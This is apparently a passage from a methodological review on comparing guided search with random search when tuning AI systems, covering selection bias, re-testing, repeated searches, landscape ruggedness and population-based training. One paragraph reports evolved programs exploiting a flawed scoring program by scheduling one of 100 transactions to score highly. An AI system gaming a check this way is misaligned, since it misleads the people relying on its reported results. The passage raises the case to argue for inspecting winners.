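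Ganguly and Menzies found that the best optimiser changes with the budget even when budgets are small. They tested 106 software-engineering tasks with 30, 50, 100 and 200 evaluations, and on 58% of tasks the best optimiser changed at least once. They scored each method by how much of the gap between random search and the best possible result it closed:

(random search's distance − method's distance) / (random search's distance − best possible distance)

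Random search gets the same budget as the method, and the comparison measures how far each ends from the best possible result. If that result is 0.10, random search ends at 0.30 and the method ends at 0.22, the method closes 40% of the gap between random search and the best possible result. This scale makes tasks comparable, but the gap shrinks as random search improves with a larger budget, so closing 40% of it may then be a very small gain.

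When the best result is known, the baseline can also set the budget. *Constraint-aware Optimization in Auto-Tuning* (2026) gives every method the time that the baseline needs to get 95% of the way from the median configuration to the best one. It then scores each method over the whole run. A method that does about as well as the baseline scores 0, and one that finds the best configuration immediately scores 1. *Tuning the Tuner* (2025) uses the same kind of score when choosing an optimiser's own settings.

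For most AI tasks, where the best result is unknown, a practical procedure is:

1. Choose the resource that will run out first, such as money, machine-hours or days before a deadline, and charge everything to it, including tuning and failed runs.
2. Give both sides the same machines, cache, early-stopping rule and externally enforced limit.
3. Record the score, time and cost of every candidate, so that anyone can redraw the comparison in another unit.
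4. Run each search several times and plot its average best score so far against the resource spent.
5. Report the whole curve, including any budgets at which the lead changes hands.

Tuning then appears as a delay at the start of the curve. In the running example, 30 tuning runs would use 30 evaluations before the method's main search began, and by then blind search would already average 64.4%.

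## Testing the winner again when scores are noisy

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores selects partly for luck, so its winner's measured score is too high on average. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. It affects both blind and guided searches, but not always equally, so it can create or hide a difference between them even when their budgets match.

### Fifty equally good agents

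Suppose 50 agents each answer 100 questions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the agent's true accuracy, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The best of 50 scores averages 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the top agent scores about 61% on average, 11 points above its true accuracy, by chance alone. With 300 questions per agent, the standard error falls to 2.9 points and the top agent's average overestimate to 6.5.

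| Equally good candidates | Inflation with 100 questions each | Inflation with 300 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 7.2 points |
| 500 | 15.2 points | 8.8 points |

If every candidate has a true accuracy of 50%, a method that tests 500 candidates on 100 questions each will get a best score about four points higher, on average, than a method that tests 50. Testing more candidates on fewer questions inflates the best score much more. If a search uses 5,000 answers to test 500 of these candidates on 10 questions each, the best one will score about 94% on average.

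Real candidates do differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. If true scores have a standard deviation of s and measurement noise has one of e, the winner's score is too high on average by

κe² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected best of that many standard normal draws, or 2.25 for 50 candidates. Only noise that differs between candidates counts towards e, because an easy set of questions raises every score equally.

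In the running example, random variants averaged 58%, the best of 50 scored 65%, and the standard deviation between variants was 3.1 points. If each variant answered 500 questions, the standard error of its score would be 2.2 points, and noise would account for half the variance between variants. The best variant would then score about 61.5% on new questions, keeping only half of its seven-point lead over the average.

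Re-testing only one side biases the comparison for the same reason. If researchers re-test the blind winner but keep the method's original 66%, the method's lead grows from 1 point to 4.5. If they re-test only the method, its score may fall below the blind winner's inflated 65%.

### Agent scaffolds on competition mathematics

Gideoni and colleagues found selection bias in searches for scaffolds that answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. They compared ADAS, independent sampling from a language model (a form of blind search), and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system in which language models evolve programs. ADAS could make up to 90 evaluations, including repeats after debugging, while ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 scaffolds and independent sampling 50. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered the questions, and a scaffold could call it at most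 ten times per question.

Each search selected its winner on the AIME 2024 questions, which every scaffold answered three times, giving 90 answers per scaffold. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the three winners on AIME 2025, and all of them lost more than 10 points. They also tested majority vote, a hand-written scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. It lost only about five points. No search had selected majority vote for a high 2024 score, so its drop suggests that the 2025 questions were harder. Selection bias probably explains much of the searched scaffolds' additional loss. Majority vote also beat all three searched scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

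Gideoni and colleagues then ran every scaffold ten times on each question. The searched scaffolds' 2024 scores were lower than the scores that had got them selected. The questions were the same, so the drop can't be due to harder questions. The re-evaluation also removed the apparent differences between the searches. The probability that a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the independently sampled one was 0.49, or about even.

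The experiment is better evidence about the scoring than about the value of feedback. The ten runs retested the selected scaffolds but did not repeat the searches that had found them. The searches also used different language models to write the scaffolds, with GPT-4o for ADAS, Gemini 2.5 Pro for independent sampling, and Gemini 2.5 Pro plus two others for ShinkaEvolve.

Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers for a final score, which on AIME means ten attempts at each of the 30 questions. Repeated attempts average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which questions the competition set. If a scaffold always solves half of all such questions and always fails the other half, its score on a random set of 30 has a standard error of 9 points, however often it answers them. Comparing two scaffolds on the same questions removes part of this error, but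 estimating either one's accuracy precisely requires more questions.

### Re-testing in stages

A comparison that allows for noise can follow five steps:

1. Divide the questions into three sets, for the search, for re-testing its leaders and for the final score.
2. Re-test the best fifth of the candidates on the second set, and pick the winner from the new scores alone.
3. Score the winner on the third set and report a 95% interval with the result.
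4. Repeat the entire search with new random seeds.
5. Compare the final scores of the repeated searches by probability of improvement or, with more than two methods, probability of dominance.

Random search and the method being tested both have to go through every step. The third set of questions is necessary because the second stage also picks a winner. If the ten re-tested candidates were equally good and each answered 300 questions, the best score would still be 4.4 points too high on average.

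Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise earlier studies for reporting final scores on the same benchmark tasks they had used to evolve their harnesses (the prompts, tools and control code around an agent). When Wang and colleagues tested evolved harnesses on tasks the search had not used, the improvements carried over only to a limited extent.

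Re-testing only the leaders, which Gideoni and colleagues call an evaluation cascade, saves money. Testing 50 scaffolds on 90 questions and then re-testing the best ten on 300 takes 4,500 + 3,000 = 7,500 answers, half the 15,000 needed to test all 50 on 300 questions. But the first stage may drop the best candidate. If noise and real differences contribute equally to the spread in scores, as in the running example, the best of 50 candidates reaches the top ten about five times in six.

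With a cascade, independent sampling found a better scaffold on AIME, which also did better on the 2025 questions. But that scaffold only matched a simple majority vote over ten calls, with a 49.5% probability of improvement. Gideoni and colleagues report the cascade only for independent sampling, so it is unclear how much ShinkaEvolve would have gained from one.

A score of 60% on a single test of 300 different questions is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54.5% to 65.5%. Giving both winners the same questions makes the estimate of their difference more precise, because only the questions on which they disagree affect it. If they disagree on 20% of 300 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 if each answered a separate set.

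*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting one pool of questions many times when questions are scarce. The search has already ended by then, leaving a fixed shortlist of candidates. In each split, one part of the pool sets the candidates' weights and the other part scores them, and the final estimate averages over all the splits. Under the weighting in the main experiments, a candidate that scores 60% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 50%. The estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy and can be well below the accuracy of the candidate a developer would deploy.

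### What re-testing can and cannot repair

Hu and Tang measured the bias in loops where a small language model repeatedly writes four new versions of its own instructions and keeps the best if it beats the current one. They scored the results on 600 questions the loops had never used. When a loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high, depending on the task. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

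Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions corrected most of this. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as a typical gain, so a test on 64 questions can show that a reported improvement of 20 points is mostly luck but can't confirm an improvement of three points.

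Re-testing improved the estimates but not the search. Hu and Tang also tried loops that chose a candidate on half the selection questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. These loops finished 1.6 points behind the ones that kept the highest score, a difference within the margin of error. Splitting the questions leaves fewer for each decision, whereas the cascade on AIME added evaluations, which may be why it found a better scaffold.

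Scoring each candidate on more questions can also mean testing fewer candidates. After 2,250 scoring calls, GEPA, a system that evolves instructions, had found 91 candidates with 16 validation questions and 9 with 256. Its real gains on one task were about the same (18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256), and on another the smaller set did slightly better (3.7 points against 0.8). But with 16 questions, its validation scores overstated the gains by 26.5 points on the first task and 18.8 on the second. A developer who only wants a good prompt may reasonably search with noisy scores, as long as the reported score comes from a separate test.

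Noise also affects which candidates become parents during an evolutionary search. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes a search that scored each program-writing pipeline once, on 25 problems per generation, so one lucky answer could raise a pipeline's score by four percentage points. Scores on the paper's main benchmark fell by 5–7% when averaged over five new runs. It also found that the search run with the highest score had not produced the best pipeline.

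A search that keeps the current best candidate's old score can reject better candidates. Suppose the current best has a true score of 60 but once measured 66, and a challenger has a true score of 63. If each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the challenger beats the stored 66 only 16% of the time, but wins 76% of the time if the search re-tests both. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) also distinguishes searches that re-score the current best from those that compare new candidates with its stored score, which is biased upwards.

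A stored score that is too high is not always harmful, because it also keeps the search from accepting bad changes. In Hu and Tang's loops, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction. Drawing new questions every round removes the stored advantage, but it did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it, with three runs.

Re-testing on fresh questions does not fix a faulty scoring program either. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies 40 times each on five tasks. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible, but the scoring program did not check that a schedule included all of them. Two of the 40 runs of one strategy, AdaEvolve, found programs that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The best of these programs scored 21,277, more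 than four times the best score of either of the other strategies, and it would score just as well on new workloads. A search that tries more candidates is more likely to find such a loophole, so somebody has to inspect the winner as well as re-test it.

### Repeating the whole search

A careful test of one winner estimates how good that winner is, but another run of the same search might find a much better or worse one. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports this variation between runs for agents that improve by writing notes to themselves. Adding self-improvement increased the variance between runs in 71% of cases, and the best and worst runs of the same experiment differed by up to 10 points.

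Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined a faster method, searching for hyperparameters once and then retraining the chosen model many times. On five tasks, 100 retrainings took 21 hours, while 100 complete repeats took 1,070. When only the network's initial weights varied, 100 retrainings were at best as reliable as two complete repeats. Also varying the data split, the order of the data and every other random choice made the faster method much more reliable, and on some tasks nearly as good as full repetition. However, the study compared learning algorithms. A comparison of search methods has to repeat the search itself, because chance variation between searches is part of what the test measures.

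Repeats also show how a method benefits from several attempts. In 40 runs on one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, planning data transfers between cloud regions, the strategy EvoX had the lowest average score but the highest best score. Its results varied more than those of the other strategies, which helps a user who can run it many times and hurts one who can run it only once. The comparison should therefore match the number of runs that users will make.

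### Probability of improvement and of dominance

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of method A beats a random run of method B. The estimate is the average score over all pairs of one run from A and one from B, where a win for A counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) uses this version. A value of 0.5 means that neither method is more likely to win.

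Suppose a method, blind search and a hill climber each run three times, and each run's winner gets these scores on fresh questions:

| Search | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 64 | 66 | 69 |
| Blind search | 61 | 64 | 67 |
| Hill climber | 62 | 65 | 66 |

The method's score of 64 is higher than one blind run's score and ties another's, which gives 1.5 points. Its 66 is higher than two of the blind scores, and its 69 is higher than all three. The total is 6.5 points from 9 pairs, so the probability of improvement is 0.72.

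The probability of dominance, which Gideoni and colleagues introduced, is the chance that a method beats all its rivals at once. It takes one run from each method in every possible combination, here 27, and counts how often the method comes first, with ties for first place split evenly. The method's 64 earns 1.5 points, its 66 earns 5 and its 69 earns 9, so its probability of dominance is 15.5/27, or 0.57. Three equally good methods would each have a probability of one third. (The formula printed in the paper divides a tie only among the rivals, which would give a two-way tie a full point. Dividing by all the methods that tie agrees with the paper's description.)

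Both measures count how often a method wins but not by how much, so the average difference should be reported with them. They are also unreliable with so few runs. If two methods were identical, there would still be a one-in-five chance that the first won at least seven of the nine pairs.

Bouthillier and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the probability that method A outperforms method B. They pair runs of the two methods that use the same data split, then resample the pairs many times to see how much the estimate varies. They accept A as better if the whole interval is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75, a threshold that matched the typical size of published improvements. In simulations, this rule gave false winners about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. Comparing one run of each method gave false winners about 10% of the time and missed about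 75% of real improvements.

### How many repeats are enough

Bouthillier and colleagues also give the number of runs that each method needs to detect a true probability of improvement γ:

N = [3.29 / (√6 × (γ − 0.5))]²

The constant 3.29 sets the rates of false winners and missed improvements at 5% each. For γ = 0.75, N is 28.9, so each method needs 29 complete searches.

The formula takes a probability, so a difference in points has to be converted first. If final scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for both methods, a lead of d points gives γ = Φ(d / (σ√2)). In the running example, best-of-50 scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which can serve as σ.

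| True lead | Probability of improvement | Searches needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.60 | 182 |
| 1 point | 0.69 | 49 |
| 2 points | 0.84 | 16 |
| 3 points | 0.94 | 10 |

Confirming the method's one-point lead would therefore take 49 searches with each method. At about $300 per search, the estimated cost of an ADAS run, that is $14,700 per method, or $4,800 for a two-point lead. Accepting a 20% chance of missing a real improvement instead of 5% cuts these numbers by a little over 40%. Pairing the runs can reduce them further when the shared data accounts for much of the variation. Three runs per method, a common choice, can reliably detect only leads of several times σ.

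## Measuring how rugged a real task is, and when the NK results apply

On NK landscapes, imitation easily beat blind search when neighbouring strings had similar scores, and often lost when they did not. The experimenters set the ruggedness by choosing K. On a real task, researchers have to estimate ruggedness from a sample of evaluations, because the type of task is a poor guide to it. Ye and colleagues mapped the landscapes of nine software systems under 93 workloads. Neither a system's purpose, nor its programming language, nor the hardware it mainly relied on consistently explained the shape of its landscape.

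### Four measurements

A random walk is enough to estimate how similar neighbours' scores are. The walk starts at a random configuration, changes one randomly chosen setting at a time whether or not the score improves, and scores every step. Chen, Liang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy*, calculate the autocorrelation

r = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yᵢ₊₁ − ȳ) / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

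where yᵢ is the i-th score, ȳ is the average score and the upper sum runs over consecutive pairs. The table shows an invented walk of eight steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 58 | 60 | 62 | 61 | 57 | 55 | 54 | 57 |
| Difference from the average of 58 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Multiplied by the next difference | 0 | 8 | 12 | −3 | 3 | 12 | 4 | |

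The products in the last row add up to 36 and the squared differences to 56, so r = 36/56, or 0.64. The same scores in the order 58, 54, 62, 57, 60, 55, 61, 57 would give r = −0.71.

Ye and colleagues count an r of 0.5 or more as smooth and 0.2 or less as highly rugged. Eight scores are too few to place a task on this scale, because even when the scores on a landscape are unrelated, r typically differs from zero by about 1/√n for n scores, which is 0.35 for eight scores and 0.1 for 100. A smooth result also doesn't guarantee that copying will work. A 12-bit NK landscape with K = 4 has a correlation of 0.58, yet Fontanari's larger groups got stuck on such landscapes when they copied often.

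Fitness-distance correlation measures whether scores tend to improve closer to the best configuration. It is the correlation between each configuration's shortfall from the best score and its number of steps from the best configuration. For the eight-row table of document-lookup settings, it is 0.72. By a common rule of thumb, scores guide a search towards the best configuration if the value is at least 0.15 and mislead it if the value is −0.15 or less. On a real task, researchers don't know the best configuration and must use the best one in their sample, so the value can change when they find a better one. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) adds that a value near zero is a poor guide to how hard the search is, because connected local maxima do not trap it.

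To estimate the share of local maxima, researchers can draw random configurations and score the neighbours of each until one beats it or all have been scored. On a completely random landscape with 30 neighbours per configuration, this means scoring about 4 neighbours on average (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/30) instead of all 30. The natural comparison is the expected share of local maxima on such a landscape, 1/(number of neighbours + 1). In the eight-row table, two of the eight rows are local maxima, which is the share random scores would give on average, even though the table's fitness-distance correlation is high.

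The number of maxima is a weak guide to difficulty. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) compared it with a measure based on 5,000 random uphill walks per landscape and found only a weak correlation for most types of landscape. Uphill walks from random starting points are more useful because they show how often a climber ends somewhere good. If 21% of starting points lead to the best configuration, 20 random starts have a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

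Researchers who have already run a blind baseline can estimate the share of near-best configurations without further runs, by calculating the fraction of random draws that scored within a chosen margin of the best. This share is the q in the earlier rule that about 3/q draws give a 95% chance of success, and it is the only one of the four measurements that predicts how well blind search will do.

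In the running example, a walk of 100 steps would use twice the method's budget of 50 evaluations. Measuring ruggedness therefore makes sense mainly when many searches will run on the same kind of task.

### Noise and the choice of neighbours

Noisy scores make a smooth landscape look rugged. If true scores have a standard deviation of s and independent measurement noise has one of e, the expected correlation between neighbours shrinks by the factor

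s² / (s² + e²)

Noise can make a smooth task look moderately rugged. When noise accounts for half the variance in scores, as it did for variants that each answered 500 questions, a true correlation of 0.8 is measured as 0.4. Scoring every configuration on the walk twice corrects for this. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the factor by which noise shrinks the measured correlation, so dividing by that factor recovers the true value. Averaging repeated measurements also reduces the noise. Chen and colleagues used data in which each score was the average or median of 3 to 23 measurements.

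Noise can also create local maxima where none exist. On a flat plateau, noise makes every configuration equally likely to score highest among itself and its neighbours, so the share of apparent maxima is the same as on a completely random landscape. This matters most near the top, where a map made from single runs could look jagged even if the region were flat. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), hyperparameters caused more variation than random seeds over the whole search, but about the same amount among the best 25% of configurations.

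The definition of a neighbour affects every measurement except the share of near-best configurations. *EXATUNE* (Dick and Lonsway, 2026), which scores every point on eight hyperparameter grids, puts the options of a categorical setting in alphabetical order and counts only adjacent options as neighbours. For one model, this makes the solver "svd" a neighbour of "sparse_cg" but not of "cholesky", only because of spelling. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (Huang and Li, 2023) counts a switch between any two options as one step.

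For numerical settings, how rugged a task looks depends on the step size. If the correlation is 0.9 between learning rates 0.01 apart and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, it is only 0.59 between rates 0.05 apart. The same task therefore looks smoother on a finer grid. It makes sense to define neighbours by the moves of the method being tested. If population-based training multiplies hyperparameters by 1.2 or 0.8, the relevant correlation is between configurations that differ by those factors.

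### What the maps of hyperparameters show

Huang and Li mapped about 1,500 landscapes containing more than 11 million configurations. The landscapes covered six kinds of model, including decision trees, gradient-boosted trees and convolutional networks, on 63 data sets. Most were smooth, and many had a single optimum. Some, especially those of decision trees, had up to dozens of local optima, but few starting points led to any of them. Many one-step changes made almost no difference to performance, and the landscapes became flatter near the optimum. Huang and Li attribute this flatness to the small number of settings that affect performance. Architecture-search landscapes had considerably more local optima.

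The study is dated in some respects, since it included no transformers or language models. Its grids also focused on ranges that people use in practice, so it found its broad plateaus of good settings in search spaces that experts had already narrowed. A wider space might contain far more bad configurations.

The eight maps by Dick and Lonsway contain 285,080 configurations. The paper uses Moran's I to measure how similar neighbours' scores are. Moran's I is the product of two neighbours' differences from the average score, averaged over all pairs of neighbours and divided by the variance of all scores. Like r, it is close to 1 on a smooth landscape and close to 0 on a random one. In the table, a "near-best" score is below the best by at most 5% of the full range of scores. The last two columns show how far below the best score a search was after 100 trials. Optuna is a widely used optimiser,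 run here with the TPE method.

| Model and data set | Configurations | Moran's I | Fitness-distance correlation | Near-best share | Random search's gap | Optuna's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, handwritten digits | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.62 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Random forest, income | 70,200 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 21.6% | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| Boosted trees, gestational diabetes | 4,862 | 0.72 | 0.11 | under 0.1% | 0.0017 | 0.0020 |
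| Boosted trees, maternal risk | 4,862 | 0.87 | −0.12 | 8.6% | 0.0050 | 0.0030 |
| Boosted trees, Titanic survival | 112,320 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 12.7% | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |
| Nearest neighbours, wine | 32,040 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 2.0% | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, diabetes | 8,316 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 57.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted trees, house prices | 51,480 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 54.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |

All eight landscapes are smooth by Ye and colleagues' scale. Four have a fitness-distance correlation between −0.15 and 0.15, so a configuration's distance from the best one is a poor predictor of its score. Dick and Lonsway describe some of these as deceptive, but none falls below their own threshold of −0.15.

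Across the seven data sets with results, random search ended 0.0022 below the best score on average and Optuna 0.0011 below. Optuna did better than random search on four, worse on one and the same on two. Both average gaps are tiny. Optuna's largest advantage, on the Titanic data, corresponds to about 5 of 1,309 passengers. Dick and Lonsway report no repeated runs, so chance could account for some of these differences. The gaps are also probably overestimated, because the best score on each map is the highest of thousands of noisy scores.

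The gestational diabetes map shows that a narrow peak can matter very little. Essentially one configuration has the best score, and 100 random draws would have a 2% chance of finding it. Random search missed it but still came within 0.0017 of the best score, a difference of about 6 of 3,525 patients.

The wine map is the most rugged of the eight by Dick and Lonsway's ruggedness index, and 35% of its configurations count as local maxima. Part of that ruggedness may be an artefact. Two of its six settings, the neighbour-search algorithm and its leaf size, affect speed and should not change the predictions, so every configuration has neighbouring configurations with the same score. The paper's formal definition counts ties as maxima, so one flat peak can add dozens to the count. With only 178 wines, one extra correct prediction also moves the score by more than half a percentage point.

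Other search spaces are less smooth. *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) found a share of local optima comparable to that of a completely random 20-bit NK landscape, and only weak correlations between even the closest configurations. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) reports rugged landscapes with many local optima when language models write algorithms, particularly for combinatorial problems. The structure varied with the task and the language model.

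### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and its hyperparameter landscapes look less benign. *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) tested three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on up to 21 environments, with 256 configurations for each pairing of algorithm and environment and ten random seeds per configuration. In its map of DQN learning to balance a pole, settings with high scores sit right next to settings that almost fail.

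They then gave several optimisers 32 training runs each. Random search performed nearly as well as SMAC, a leading model-based optimiser, on PPO and SAC. Becktepe and colleagues suggest that rugged landscapes like the one in the pole-balancing map may explain this. But that map is from DQN, the one algorithm on which SMAC clearly beat random search. Each optimiser also ran only five times per task, so the explanation remains uncertain.

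The landscape can also change while an agent trains. Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, divided training into three or four phases. In each phase they trained 128 configurations with five seeds, all starting from the best agent of the previous phase. The best region moved a lot for DQN and PPO. For SAC, the best discount factors stayed in the same range, while more learning rates came close to the best result by the end.

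Mohan and colleagues also classify most configurations as "multimodal", up to 80% of them for PPO in the last phase, meaning that results split into separate groups across seeds, so the same settings sometimes work and sometimes fail. This does not mean that the landscape has many local maxima, although the paper contrasts the finding with earlier reports of benign landscapes. Some of the peaks' movement may also be noise, since five seeds give an imprecise average when results split like this. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) tracks the whole region of settings that reach at least 80% of the best result across four training phases, which depends less on one lucky configuration.

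### Which differences favour which side

NK experiments differ from real AI tasks in at least seven ways. The table gives the likely effect of each difference and whether that effect is based on evidence or inference.

| NK experiments | Real AI tasks | Favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand strings | Often billions of configurations | Guided search, if only the best will do | NK runs on longer strings |
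| One best string to find | Many near-best configurations | Blind search | Complete maps |
| Every bit matters | Few settings matter, wide plateaus | Blind search over mutation | Inference |
| Bits | Numbers and categories | Guided search, for numbers | Partly inference |
| Exact scores | Noisy scores | Blind search | Inference |
| Fixed landscape | Best settings can move during training | Either side | Movement observed, effect inferred |
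| Random moves | Proposals from experts or language models | Blind search | Inference |

Whether the NK results apply probably depends most on the goal. On the income data, blind search without repeats would need about 35,100 draws on average to find the best configuration, but 13 draws give a 95% chance of finding a near-best one. NK studies that count updates until the best string appears therefore exaggerate how badly blind search does on tasks like this. Guided search is more useful when the last fraction of a point matters, as Optuna's smaller average gap suggests.

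In most of Becktepe and colleagues' experiments, only two to four of the 10 to 13 hyperparameters had a noticeable effect. If three of 12 matter, a mutation that changes one random setting changes none of those three 75% of the time, whereas each random draw tries new values for all three. Copying one feature at a time from a leader also wastes moves on settings that don't matter. Optimisers that model the scores can learn which settings matter, so this disadvantage applies mainly to simple mutation and imitation. Plateaus slow down a search on smooth landscapes, but *Human search in a fitness landscape* reports that they help on rugged ones.

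Numerical settings probably favour guided search because they allow small steps. A slight change to a learning rate usually gives a similar result, whereas flipping a bit in an NK landscape replaces K + 1 contributions with unrelated numbers. Categorical settings have no small steps. Dick and Lonsway attribute the ruggedness of the wine map to these settings, although the ties and the small data set may explain much of it.

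Noisy scores affect blind search only when it picks its winner, but they affect imitation at every update, when searchers may copy a leader whose high score was partly luck. Noise could also help a group stuck on a local maximum, because re-scoring the leader may lower its rank. None of the NK studies tested this.

A moving landscape favors methods that can change their settings during training. Random search with fixed settings can't follow the best region, although a blind baseline could draw random schedules instead. But copying whichever settings lead early can leave a population with too little variety to adapt later. The problem may be smaller outside reinforcement learning. Huang and Li found that rankings on NASBench-201, an architecture benchmark, were already reasonable after 10 of 200 training epochs.

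Informed proposals can make blind search very strong. In Huang and Li's data, the top 10% of configurations on one data set typically had a similarity of about 40% to the top 10% on another (the number in both groups divided by the number in either), so about 57% of one group also belonged to the other. On a new data set, a blind sampler that drew only from the top group of an earlier one would then need 4 draws for a 95% chance of finding a top-10% configuration, while uniform sampling would need 29. A guided search can start from the same proposals, but it has less left to gain from feedback. Language models also propose changes that depend on what a program does, and NK experiments with random bit flips do not test how well that works.

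### Language-model agents that see each other's results

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tests imitation among AI systems more directly. Sixteen agents, each running the open model gpt-oss-120b, searched a 101-by-101 grid of hidden payoffs from 0 to 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a cell after seeing its own results and those of three neighbours in a network. Each agent was told to maximise its total payoff. The experiment used 60 landscapes and eight networks, for 480 games per type of agent.

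| Type of agent | Average payoff in the last round | Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choices | 39–47 | 11% |
| Language model, default instructions | 84–91 | 25–54% |
| Language model, told to start at random | 93–97 | 62–76% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 97–100 | 91–99% |

The ranges cover three levels of difficulty, and the 11% is an average over all three levels. The Bayesian agents fit a statistical model to the same information and use the model to pick the next cell.

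The payoff column understates how well blind search can do, because the random agents never return to a good cell. If they drew at random for 14 rounds and then repeated the best cell that they or their neighbours had seen, each would have 56 draws to choose from. On the hardest landscapes, 5% of cells have a payoff of at least 80, so an agent would have a 94% chance of finishing with a payoff that high. The last column is a fairer comparison, since it uses the best cell that each group found in its 240 choices. The language-model agents still beat random choice by a wide margin there, so feedback clearly helped them.

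The agents also converged quickly. With default instructions, they chose the centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, which wasted almost all of the first round. Adding a sentence that told them to start at random raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.4 points, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3. Agents that started at random then chose a cell within three units of a neighbour's previous choice 86% of the time, compared with 54% for human players in an earlier experiment. By the last round, the average distance between these agents had fallen from about 50 cells to 2 or 3, while the human players were still about 10 apart.

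The Bayesian agents copied about 75% of the time and did best, so frequent copying was not harmful in itself. The correlation between an agent's copying rate and its payoff was 0.87 to 0.90 for the Bayesian agents, compared with 0.25 for the default language-model agents. He et al. conclude that the language-model agents copied positions without paying much attention to payoffs. Part of the difference in correlation may reflect where the groups settled, because agents gathered on a lower peak count as copying just as much as agents gathered on the highest peak but earn less.

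Shorter paths between agents raised payoffs slightly, even on the hardest landscapes. This does not contradict the finding that fewer links help large groups on NK landscapes, because each agent had exactly three links in all eight networks. The task also suits guided search, since it has only two numerical settings, exact payoffs and a dominant peak. The study used one language model and had no group of agents working alone, so it cannot show how much the agents gained from seeing each other's results.

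## Judging population-based training against independent runs

Population-based training applies imitative search to neural networks while they train. Weak networks copy both the weights and the hyperparameters of a leading network. A fair test has to separate the two effects, because copying weights can raise scores even if the hyperparameters don't change.

### One round, step by step

With five networks and one hyperparameter, the learning rate, a round of the method that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced works like this (the numbers are invented):

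1. All five networks train in parallel for a set number of steps, each at its own learning rate.
2. Each network takes the same validation test. Network A, with a learning rate of 0.001, comes first with 71. Network E, with a learning rate of 0.01, comes last with 38.
3. E is in the bottom 20% and A is in the top 20%, so E discards its own weights and learning rate and copies A's.
4. E multiplies the copied learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, which gives 0.0008 or 0.0012.
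5. All five resume training, and the cycle repeats until the training budget runs out.

The search uses about as much training as five independent runs and finishes in about the time of one. Its imitation is more drastic than Fontanari's, in which a searcher copies one bit at a time and its score may fall. E copies everything at once, so its score jumps from 38 to about 71.

### What fixed settings cannot do

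Random search usually draws each run's settings once and keeps them fixed, so it cannot lower a learning rate halfway through training or rescue a run that has collapsed.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has two workers and two coordinates. Each worker's fixed setting lets it improve only one coordinate, so both end at about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. If the weaker worker copies the better one's position every four steps and slightly changes direction, the pair reaches the optimum. Most of the gain came from copying. But the example understates how well random search can do, because almost any random setting that puts some weight on both coordinates would also reach the optimum, given enough steps.

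In the original experiments, population-based training beat random search with the same number of workers in three sets of games. It raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games and from 36% to 39% on six StarCraft II tasks. On DeepMind Lab, copying only weights or adapting only hyperparameters did worse than doing both.

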